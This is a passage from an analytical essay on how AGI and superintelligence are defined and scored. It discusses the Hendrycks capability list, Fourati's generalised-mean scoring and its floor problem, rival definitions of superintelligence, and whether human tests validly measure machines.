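No comparable score for a later model seems to have been published. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its AI scores from the same table. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 in a good harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100. Adam Khoja, who helped write the original paper, put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95 at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. He later said that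 newer models had made him more confident in this forecast, but he did not give their scores.

### Letting strengths make up for weaknesses

Adding up points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A scoring rule's compensability is the degree to which it allows this. For example, GPT-5 scores 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage, an average of 5.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this overstates how general a system is. He proposes a family of averages called the generalised mean, in which one number, p, controls how much compensation the rule allows:

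score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Each s is the score for one ability and n is the number of abilities. Take a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another:

- With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, which is 50.
- With p = 0, where the formula itself would divide by zero, its limit is the geometric mean. For two scores, that is the square root of their product: √(90 × 10) = 30.
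- With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is 18.
- As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lower score, 10.

A system that scored 50 on both abilities would get 50 under every one of these rules. Lower values of p punish only unevenness.

To avoid relying on a single value of p, Fourati calculates the score for every value from −1 to 1, plots the results as a curve, and takes the curve's average height, which he calls the area under the curve (AUC). He applies this method to the ten published scores, using the original 58 for GPT-5.

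| Scoring rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% |
| AUC | 7% | 24% |

He also tried the method on newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but he used 17 unrelated benchmarks instead of the ten abilities, so those results cannot be added to the table.

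Fourati's general complaint is fair. Skill at calculus doesn't make up for amnesia in an assistant that has to manage a six-month project. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this point when they compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest components.

His psychological evidence is weaker. He notes that people who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others, but this correlation doesn't show that a mind needs all of them. He also cites research in which limited working memory or slow processing held back reasoning and learning. That is better evidence that some abilities depend on others, but it covers only some of the ten, and rhythm and arithmetic, for example, may have very little to do with each other.

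### Working out the geometric mean by hand

In the table, GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 16 per cent only because of a technical adjustment. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would otherwise make the result 0 per cent.

To find it, write GPT-5's scores as fractions and multiply the nine that aren't zero, using the original 0.5 for working memory:

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.009072

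Fourati replaces any zero with a small positive number, or floor, of 0.000001 so that the formulas still work. Multiplying the product of the other nine scores by this floor gives 0.000000009072. Because there are ten scores, he then takes the tenth root, which is about 0.157, or 16 per cent.

Now change the floor and leave everything else alone:

| Number that replaces the zero | GPT-5's geometric mean |
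|---|---|
| 0 (no replacement) | 0% |
| 0.000001 | 16% |
| 0.0001 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 50% |

Every row is for the same model, GPT-5, yet raising the floor from a millionth to a hundredth more than doubles its score and raises the AUC from 24 to about 36 per cent. The score also depends on the units. Fourati's main formula uses scores out of 100, and with a floor of 0.000001 on that scale the geometric mean would be 10 per cent. The published figure of 16 per cent is correct only if the scores are fractions of 1.

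Fourati suggests that the floor could represent the smallest competence a test can detect. If so, the size of the floor should depend on the test. An evaluator who asks 100 memory questions can't detect a success rate much below 1 in 100, so 0.01 would be a reasonable floor. Detecting a success rate of one in a million would take about a million questions.

The floor also distorts the measure of progress. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 with a memory score of 30 per cent and all other scores unchanged, and notes that its results improve substantially. The geometric mean rises from 16 to 55 per cent. But more than half of that increase comes from the first percentage point of memory, even though a system that remembered one thing in a hundred would still be useless as a long-term assistant. That first point raises the mean from 16 to 39 per cent, and the other 29 points raise it by only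 16 more.

The same thing happens within each ability. When Fourati recalculates GPT-5's reasoning score with a weighted geometric mean, it drops from 70 to 19 per cent, which he takes as a sign that the original score was inflated. Nearly all of the drop comes from one lost point for adaptation, which Hendrycks and colleagues test with a card-sorting game.

The case of a blind adult shows why these rules should not be applied to every ability. Such a person could earn at most 85 points on the Hendrycks list, but the geometric mean of the same scores, with Fourati's floor, would be 23 per cent, and the lowest-score rule would give zero. A rule that doesn't let strengths make up for weaknesses suits only the abilities that general intelligence requires, so a judge has to decide which those are before choosing the formula.

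### Does agreement with ARC-AGI-2 support the measure?

Fourati supports the AUC by comparing it with scores on other tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5 Pro scored about 18 per cent and GPT-5 High, another version of the model, about 10. He considers these scores closer to the AUC of 24 than to the arithmetic mean of 58. GPT-4 scored roughly 6 per cent on a hard set of reasoning questions called BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to its AUC of 7.

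This is weak support, because the percentages measure different things. An ARC-AGI-2 score is the share of puzzles solved, and the test's designers could have raised or lowered every score by making the puzzles easier or harder. MindCube, a test of spatial navigation, would instead favour the arithmetic mean, since Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 scored 59.7 per cent on it, close to its average of 58.

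The explanation for the match doesn't work either. GPT-5's AUC is low mainly because it has no long-term memory, but ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles don't require long-term memory. A developer could raise a model's ARC-AGI-2 score by training it on similar puzzles without improving its memory. The match also depends on the choice of floor, since a floor of 0.01 would make the AUC twice GPT-5 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score.

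A proper test would need many models scored on the same ten abilities. Researchers could then check whether the AUC or the plain average better predicted success at a task that uses all ten, such as running a small business for several months. Two models are too few, especially as both measures rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.

### Reporting the profile

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead. A system could score 90 per cent overall with zero for long-term memory storage and full marks for everything else. They say this form of amnesia would severely limit what the system could do, and they recommend that evaluators report the whole cognitive profile as well as the total.

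Another system could reach 90 by scoring 90 per cent on every ability.

| Scoring rule | Full marks on nine abilities, no memory storage | 90% on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90% | 90% |
| Geometric mean, floor of 0.01 | 63% | 90% |
| Geometric mean, floor of 0.000001 | 25% | 90% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 90% |

Suppose a law firm could use either system on a case that lasts a year. The forgetful one would need a new briefing every morning unless it had outside notes, while the other would make a few more mistakes but remember what the client said months earlier. For a one-off translation, the firm might prefer the forgetful one. The totals don't show these differences, and switching to a stricter average would only replace one unexplained number with another. Fourati agrees that no single number can capture intelligence, and suggests publishing the arithmetic mean alongside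 the stricter measures.

The profile should include the scores within each ability, because each of the ten ability scores is also a total. GPT-5 scored 6 out of 10 for auditory processing, with full marks for transcribing speech and zero for both rhythm and judging whether two made-up words rhyme.

To turn a profile into a verdict, the judge should decide before testing which abilities the definition treats as essential and set a minimum score for each, such as the median of the human sample. A system that misses any of these minimums fails, however well it does elsewhere. Other abilities, which might include sight, can count towards a total, but a low score on one of them doesn't fail the system by itself.

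GPT-5 falls short of AGI under all of these scoring rules, so the choice between them affects only how far short it appears to be. The choice will matter more when a system scores near 100. Khoja's forecast is about a score above 95, and a model could reach 96 while earning only 6 of the 10 points for remembering what it has learned.

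## Where superintelligence begins

A system as good as one highly proficient adult would score all 100 points on the Hendrycks list, and so would a system better than every mathematician and novelist who ever lived. A definition of superintelligence has to go beyond that maximum and specify whom the system must beat, at which tasks, and by how much.

### From one clever person to organised humanity

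The statistician I. J. Good gave an early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His "ultra-intelligent machine" can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It must therefore outperform the best individual at every intellectual activity, such as the top chemist at chemistry and the top negotiator at negotiating, but it doesn't have to outperform a thousand chemists working together. Good doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

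In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *AI as IA*, 2025). This definition allows some exceptions and does not specify which humans. His earlier essay with the same title (Bostrom, 2009) was stricter and required a superintelligence to surpass the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain.

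In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The accompanying text describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the one-sentence statement itself doesn't define superintelligence.

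"All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together, and these are very different standards. No single engineer could design a passenger jet in a whole career, but a company's engineers can do it together. A system somewhat better than the best engineer at every part of the job would outperform each person separately, but it might still be far less capable than the company.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the second sense. It defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. For example, if tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, the system would have to reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building a superintelligence to solve the problem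 for them.

Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it would barely change its performance. They rejected this definition partly because it could be much harder to meet, since people keep getting more capable as their tools improve.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished three ways for an intellect to be "super". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

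A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind does, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would get through ten years of uninterrupted thought in about nine hours. That would be decisive in a contest with a deadline. But if a typical person couldn't work out general relativity in ten years, the fast copy couldn't do it in nine hours either, so it would not meet Good's definition in physics.

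A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *collective superintelligence*, its overall performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Companies and scientific fields are plausibly cognitive systems too, so it has to outperform organised groups of people as well as individuals. It suits work that can be divided into parts, such as checking a million contracts, but is less useful when each step depends on the last.

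A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't, much as people can do things that other animals can't. Bostrom argued that any of the three forms could eventually produce the others, so in the long run they could all accomplish the same tasks. A judge therefore has to test what the system itself can do within a stated time. Otherwise the fast copy of a typical mind would get credit for physics that only its successors could do.

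### The levels of Morris and colleagues

Morris and colleagues treat superintelligence as the top level of a scale. Their grid has one axis for performance and another for generality. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example, as of September 2023 |
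|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Paying people online to do small tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
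| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of people | AlphaFold | None; this would be ASI |

AlphaFold belongs in the bottom row of the narrow column because it predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than the world's top scientists but does nothing else. It would need more breadth to become a superintelligence. ChatGPT is in the general column, four rows above AlphaFold, because it was no better than "Emerging" at most tasks in 2023. It would need more skill to become a superintelligence.

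The last step on the performance axis is larger than it looks in percentiles. If a million people have a skill, a system at the 99th percentile is still behind 10,000 of them. Morris and colleagues think the definition in OpenAI's Charter corresponds best to level 4, and they match most other well-known definitions of AGI to level 2.

Their top level is easier to reach than Good's standard for two reasons. First, a system's rating depends on its performance on most tasks, so a superintelligence could still do some things badly. They decline to set an exact share of tasks, but expect it to be very high and probably below 100 per cent. Second, they don't require any margin, so a system that was only slightly better than the best person at every task would count as a superintelligence, even though it would not "far surpass" anyone.

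### Putting a number on the margin

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) replaces words such as "far" and "greatly" with a formula. It compares the system with groups of experts, or with the best automated alternative, on several families of tasks. For each family:

margin = (system's average score − experts' average score) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Here n is the number of tasks in the family, and s is the standard deviation of the system's lead across those tasks. A margin of at least 2 would meet the proposal's suggested threshold.

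This formula measures confidence that a lead exists, not how large it is. Suppose the system leads the experts by 1 point out of 100, and s is 10. With 25 tasks, the margin is 1 ÷ (10 ÷ 5), or 0.5, and the system fails. With 2,500 tasks and the same 1-point lead, the margin is 1 ÷ (10 ÷ 50), or 5, and the system passes easily. A judge who wants superintelligence to mean a large lead must therefore also set a minimum lead.

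The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead applies the term "superintelligence" to any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition depends on a single task, performed against all of humanity, so a system could qualify even if it were poor at other tasks, such as writing novels. Nobody can safely run this test, so the draft relies on limits that inspectors could check, such as a cap on the computation used in training.

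| Definition | Compared with | Range of tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any one person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans", not specified | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" |
| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | Every person | Most cognitive tasks | Any lead |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | "All humans", separately or together | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" |
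| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Groups of experts or the best automated alternative | Every family of tasks tested | Statistically significant |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks | Reliably better, perhaps ten times as fast |
| Draft treaty | Humanity | Destroying humanity | Enough to succeed |

The best individual in each field is the most practical comparison for a claim about a system's intelligence. Evaluators can find such people and give them the same tasks as the system. They can't hire tens of thousands of experts for ten years, although the record of a whole scientific field sometimes provides a rough substitute.

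### The same list, or new abilities?

Most definitions of superintelligence require the same abilities as definitions of AGI, but at a higher level. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says AGI often means an AI that can match people at all tasks, and he reserves "superintelligence" for a system that goes far beyond that.

To find out whether a system is better than the best people, evaluators need tasks that the best people can't complete perfectly. Raising the pass mark on an existing list won't achieve this for some items, because people can already get them completely right, such as recalling the warranty period in a document or the name of someone they met yesterday. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields that could do harder tasks, such as proving unsolved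 theorems, writing extremely good novels, and building difficult software from scratch. A computer can check some proofs, but the novels would need human judges, who may disagree.

A system could also exceed the human range in breadth without exceeding it in any single skill. If it matched experts in law, surgery planning, Finnish poetry and every other field, no human would have the same range of abilities. Genewein and colleagues call this a form of superintelligence that falls between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

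They take their idea of a single scale from the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could simulate:

score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × V

V is how well the agent does on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task with a 3-bit description gets a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description gets 1/1,024, so simple tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate the full score, and Genewein and colleagues use it only to clarify what "more intelligent" means. On this scale a superintelligence needs a higher score than an AGI, but some of the extra points could come from tasks that no person has attempted.

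Morris and colleagues give examples of such tasks, including decoding thoughts from brain signals and talking to animals. They say a superintelligence might do these things, but they don't require it. That seems right for a definition. If people can't do a task at all, there is no human score to beat, and a system that far outperformed people at everything they can do should still count as superintelligent even if it couldn't talk to animals.

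### Fast learners and self-improvers

Some researchers would define the goal by how a system learns. Ilya Sutskever discussed his version with Patel in November 2025, and The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever's New Playbook for AGI* summarizes it as "A superintelligent fifteen year old that can learn any job extremely fast". The newsletter presents this as a description of AGI, so the same learner could be called either AGI or superintelligence.

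Such a learner would fail every definition in the table on its first day, because a teenager who has never studied medicine can't outperform doctors. What happens later depends on how fast it learns and how good it becomes. Suppose it learns accountancy in a week, about 200 times as fast as a person who needs four years. It could learn at that superhuman speed and still stop improving at the level of an average accountant.

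Copying could make the learner much broader. Genewein and colleagues note that a digital system can duplicate its memory exactly and share experience among its copies. A thousand copies could each spend the same week learning a different job and then combine what they know. Current systems would probably lose some of that knowledge in combining it, given how much they forgot in the 2026 experiments on continual learning.

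Goldfeder and colleagues' goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, requires a system to eventually outperform people. They object to human baselines because self-play and simulation can take a system beyond anything it could copy from people. That is a good reason not to train a system only by imitation, but showing that it outperforms people still requires comparing it with them.

Other proposals add self-improvement. Good derived it from his definition, reasoning that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* makes sustained self-improvement a separate condition for its top level. Genewein and colleagues instead treat it as one of four possible routes from AGI to ASI, along with scaling, a new approach to AI, and large groups of agents working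 together.

A list of superhuman abilities should include the ability to design better AI, but not sustained self-improvement, which also depends on chips, electricity and permission. If a government banned one of two identical systems from doing AI research, only the other would keep improving, but the two would be equally intelligent on the day of the ban. The phrase "virtually all" allows exceptions, unlike Good's "all", so a judge could exempt AI research and call a system superintelligent even though it couldn't improve itself.

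### Superhuman at mathematics first

AI systems have surpassed people at some tasks before matching them at others. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes systems that can beat the smartest people in some intellectual competitions but remain "spikey" and have serious weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks because today's models already are.

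Mathematics is the clearest case. In 2023, chatbots were worse at it than a competent adult. By December 2026, leading systems had become "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems" (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), the formal proof is a computer-checkable archive of 17 million lines.

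*Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), by Techno | Phil | oSoph, quotes djbinder's count of the top 300 open problems in mathematics. Of the 95 resolved in 2026, AI systems, alone or with people, resolved 88, and people without AI resolved seven. The comparison group is close to organised humanity, because any mathematician in the world could have worked on these problems.

The count still doesn't show that AI alone outdid mathematicians twelve to one. Some of the 88 results came from people and AI working together, as the Riemann proof did, and a mathematician who would once have worked alone may now use a model. Mathematics also involves deciding what is worth proving, not just finding solutions.

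These systems also fail to solve most of the problems they try. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 per cent of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6 per cent of the problems posed. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AIs 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3 per cent.

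Adamczewski and Bloom chose only open problems, so nobody had solved any of them at the time. The model's score of 3 per cent shows that much of mathematics remains unsolved, but it doesn't show that the model is worse at mathematics than people are.

On other tasks, systems from the same months did worse than ordinary adults. Under definitions limited to cognitive tasks, the trouble that models had with laundry in the humanoid tests would not count against them, but being unable to remember the previous day without notes would.

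An AI system could become superintelligent without first being a human-level AGI. Under a definition that sets a minimum for each ability, a system that is far better than anyone at nine essential abilities but has no long-term memory isn't an AGI. If its developers then gave it an excellent memory, it would become an AGI and a superintelligence at the same time.

### How each wording would classify an uneven system

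Suppose a judge tests an AI system on 100 cognitive tasks and finds the following profile. The numbers are invented, but their unevenness resembles that of AI systems in late 2026.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Share of wages | System compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, and other work that a computer can check | 10 | 5% | Far better than anyone |
| Writing, analysis and routine programming | 65 | 60% | Better than the median skilled adult, worse than the best |
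| Dealing with people, and projects that need months of memory | 25 | 35% | Worse than the median skilled adult |

This system is not a superintelligence under "all domains", since a single task from either of the last two rows would rule it out. It also fails under "virtually all". Even if the judge allowed five exceptions, the system would need to be far better than anyone at 95 tasks, and it is that good at only 10.

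The system performs at or above the median on 75 of the 100 tasks. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, it is a Competent AGI if "most" tasks means more than half, but only Emerging if "most" means the very high share they expect. Its exceptional skill at proving theorems doesn't change either rating.

The system is better than the median worker at work that earns 65 per cent of wages, so it would count as AGI under one reading of "most economically valuable work" in the OpenAI Charter. It is better than the best workers at work that earns only 5 per cent. The theorems again count for little, because this definition depends much more on how well a system does everyday professional work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (October 2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's results, though he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas could find practical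 uses for some of them.

Suppose the next version becomes far better than anyone at the 65 tasks in the middle row, while the last row stays the same. It would then be superhuman at 75 tasks. If "most" means more than half, it would be a superintelligence on the scale of Morris and colleagues. Yet it would still fail a definition of AGI that required at least median ability at remembering and at dealing with people.

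If ASI is supposed to be a stronger form of AGI, a system can't be superintelligent without being generally intelligent. A judge can apply this rule by requiring the system to meet the AGI minimum on every essential ability before counting the tasks it does better than the best people. The judge also has to fix the list of tasks before counting exceptions. Otherwise, the 25 tasks in the last row could be grouped under one heading out of ten, making the new version superhuman in nine domains out of ten and "virtually all" sound reasonable.

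## Whether passing a list shows general intelligence

Fixing the tasks and the scoring rule in advance stops a judge from changing them to suit a result, but it doesn't show that the list was a good one. Passing the list proves general intelligence only if the abilities on it are together enough for general intelligence, and failing disproves it only if general intelligence requires the missing ability.

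### Necessary, sufficient and complete

One clear counterexample is enough to show that general intelligence doesn't require an ability. Blind and deaf people show this for sight and hearing, and the patient Henry Molaison casts doubt on the need for long-term memory. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of his brain to treat his epilepsy, and for the 55 years until his death he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. On the Hendrycks list he would have scored close to zero for memory storage, as GPT-5 did. Yet his IQ stayed above average, and he enjoyed crosswords.

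Molaison's case shows that a person can remain intelligent without storing new memories. It doesn't show that anyone could become intelligent that way, because he had learned to speak and reason before the operation. He also needed care for the rest of his life. Memory storage is therefore easier to defend as a requirement for doing people's work than as a requirement for intelligence.

Evaluators mostly measure abilities one at a time, which makes it difficult to test whether the abilities are sufficient together. Ten abilities make 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, and ordinary work draws on many of them. Someone planning a funeral has to remember which relatives aren't speaking, judge the mood of a phone call and keep to a budget. A system made of ten excellent specialist programs could pass a test of each ability and still fail at this task if the programs couldn't share information.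 Burnell and colleagues reduce this risk by including two composite faculties, which cover some of the combinations.

*Pathways to AGI* adds that benchmarks mostly measure competence in "closed worlds", where somebody has specified the task. People often show their intelligence when goals conflict and information is missing. The paper therefore treats good benchmark results as probably necessary for a claim of AGI but not sufficient.

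Nobody can show that a list is complete. Factor analysis, the method behind the Hendrycks list, finds abilities by looking at how people's scores differ, so it can't detect an ability that nearly all adults have to the same degree. For example, nearly every adult in a conversation knows which remarks were their own. No intelligence test checks this, but a machine could get it wrong.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object to fixed lists altogether. In their example, an engineer who assumes that a robot will only ever play handball and badminton builds one that is excellent at both and fails at polo. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a whole spread of tasks:

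generality = sum over all tasks of (chance of meeting the task × score on it)

If a robot scores 90 on two sports and 0 on polo, and all three are equally likely to come up, its expected score is 60. If polo comes up only one time in ten, it is 81. Someone still has to judge how likely each task is, just as someone had to choose the tasks on a list. But evaluators can draw a fresh sample of tasks each time, which makes it harder to train a system for the test.

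### Treating AGI as a cluster concept

One answer to the counterexamples is to treat general intelligence as a cluster concept, where having enough of the typical abilities is sufficient and no single ability is necessary. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was the word "game". Many games have opponents, but patience doesn't, and a child throwing a ball against a wall can't win or lose.

Doctors use something close to a cluster to diagnose major depression. The standard American manual lists nine symptoms and requires at least five, including low mood or loss of interest. That allows 227 combinations, and two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one symptom.

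If having at least eight of the ten Hendrycks abilities were enough for AGI, a blind adult would qualify, as would Molaison and a system with no on-the-spot reasoning and no working memory. The rule allows 56 combinations, and two qualifying systems might have only six abilities in common. Someone who heard that a product was AGI wouldn't know whether it could learn a new procedure or understand speech.

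The rule for depression suggests a compromise in which one or more core abilities are required and the rest can vary. This resembles setting minimum scores for essential abilities and adding up the others. It is more informative than a pure cluster, but it reopens the argument about which abilities are essential.

### What a human test measures in a machine

Employers and schools give people short tests because the scores help predict performance on many other tasks. Someone who does well on vocabulary and puzzles will probably learn a new job quickly, since human abilities tend to be correlated.

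Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that nobody has justified inferring general intelligence from an AI's scores on human tests. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm and concluding from a reading of zero that the robot has died. Psychologists choose and score test questions using the answers of a particular human population, which doesn't include language models.

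Measurement invariance would justify the comparison. A test has this property if two test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they come from. Sühr and colleagues explain that one way to check for it is to compare a question's loading on the ability in the two groups.

Suppose a psychologist uses mental arithmetic to measure concentration. If the loading is 0.6 in people, a good score is useful evidence that a person can concentrate. In a pocket calculator the loading is 0, so a perfect score is no evidence that it can concentrate.

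The bar exam shows the practical danger of relying on such tests. Language models' results on it attracted wide attention, but Sühr and colleagues recount that a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI had made up. People who know enough law to pass rarely invent cases, so examiners have little need to test for this.

Direct evidence on measurement invariance comes mainly from personality tests. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), models of human personality fit language models' answers poorly. The questionnaires may partly explain the poor fit, since researchers who inferred a model's values from its free writing found a structure much like the human one. Neither result covers tests of ability.

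### Do a machine's abilities go together?

Language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate, which contradicts a simple version of the objection, that abilities correlate in people but not in machines. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed the scores of 19 language models on five benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, compared with typically 40 to 60 per cent in people. The figure is high partly because later models are better at everything, but it was still 77 per cent after he removed the trend over time. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

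These correlations may have a different cause from the human ones. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in models' scores appears to be a proxy for model size. Larger models have tended to do better at nearly all tasks, and human populations have no equivalent of a developer adding weights to a model.

If so, the correlations reflect how companies have built models so far, and companies can change their methods. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a popular benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's average score by training it on more law, but the researchers consider it absurd to say this would increase its general intelligence.

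The correlations may have weakened. When Krakauer divided the models by release date, the first factor's share fell from 92 per cent for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for four released from September 2024. Reasoning models appeared in the second period, but four models are far too few to establish a trend.

After removing the common factor, he also found that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, which he takes as evidence of specialisation. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because subtracting a common factor from five tests that reflect it about equally produces an average correlation of roughly −0.25 by arithmetic alone, and his average was −0.24.

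The validity problem is that nobody knows when a machine's abilities will be correlated. A high score on one test has predicted high scores on others fairly well, but the next change in training could end that.

### Broad batteries, held-out tasks and job trials

Defenders of capability lists can reply that a broad battery of tests requires less inference than a short one. Hendrycks and colleagues test a model's memory directly instead of inferring it from the model's vocabulary. This is how they found that a model with full marks for mathematics could score zero for memory storage.

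An evaluator can check the remaining inferences by setting aside some kinds of task, using a system's profile to predict how it will do on them, and then running them. Kearns did something similar with published benchmark results. A statistical model that separated a system's size from its ability predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than methods based on scaling laws did. Benchmark scores evidently carry some information about untested tasks.

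It is less clear how far that information applies beyond the tasks tested. Sühr and colleagues discuss a study that recreated the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks and found that the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. They add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and people and machines have not had the same training. A system that beats people on one set of tasks may therefore lose to them on another. Dhar and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests weren't necessarily the ones people preferred in LMArena, where users compare answers.

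Real-world checks go further by testing whether an employer would hire an AI. Todd proposes one definition of AGI under which an employer would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job. *Pathways to AGI* describes an "Economic Turing Test" suggested by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold for what he calls transformative AI is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

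A job trial can expose a failure caused by a weakness that nobody thought to put on a list. But it doesn't identify the weakness, and hiring also depends on price. A company might prefer a mediocre translator that costs almost nothing to an excellent one on a full salary. Evaluators should use the trial to find failures and the list to explain them.

### Unclear boundaries and moved ones

Even a valid test doesn't settle how much ability is enough. The boundary of AGI is vague, so some cases can't be decided, but the term still has meaning. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared reaching AGI with driving to the Bay Area. People may disagree about whether Santa Cruz is in the Bay Area, but San Francisco clearly is and Los Angeles clearly isn't. Similarly, a spam filter isn't AGI, and a system that could learn and do every human job would be AGI under almost any definition.

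Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that vague concepts such as love and justice can be useful, but argues that "AGI" was most useful as a term when AGI was still far off. When every AI system was narrow, the term was clear enough to indicate a general direction. By 2026, the best systems met some people's definitions and fell well short of others', so two people could use the term to mean very different things.

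Moving a threshold is a separate problem. Suppose a critic says that AGI means scoring 90 on a particular test, then raises the threshold to 98 when a system scores 92. Both thresholds are precise, but the critic chose the second after seeing the result.

Adding a requirement after a system passes a test can be justified, because the test may measure something other than what its designers intended. The change is more credible if the critic gave the reason before any system passed, as ARC Prize did when it warned that a near-perfect score on its games wouldn't prove AGI. It is less credible if most people would also fail the new requirement.

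People can lower a threshold for AGI as well as raise it. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, notes that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare that some near-future system is AGI. A contract can create the opposite incentive. According to *Pathways to AGI*, leaked documents showed that Microsoft and OpenAI had tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, under an agreement that would keep Microsoft from benefiting from AGI. The paper suggests such a clause may reward delay and ambiguity.

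### The charge that human-centred definitions aren't general

Goldfeder and colleagues think using humans as the target is a mistake. They want a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they list well-known definitions that they think fail at least one of these conditions.

| Definition | The fault they find | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: match a well-educated adult | Inconsistent, because human cognition isn't general | The target is clear even if the label is poor |
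| Hassabis: do nearly any cognitive task that people can | Inconsistent, because it leaves out physical tasks | A definition may limit its scope if it does so openly |
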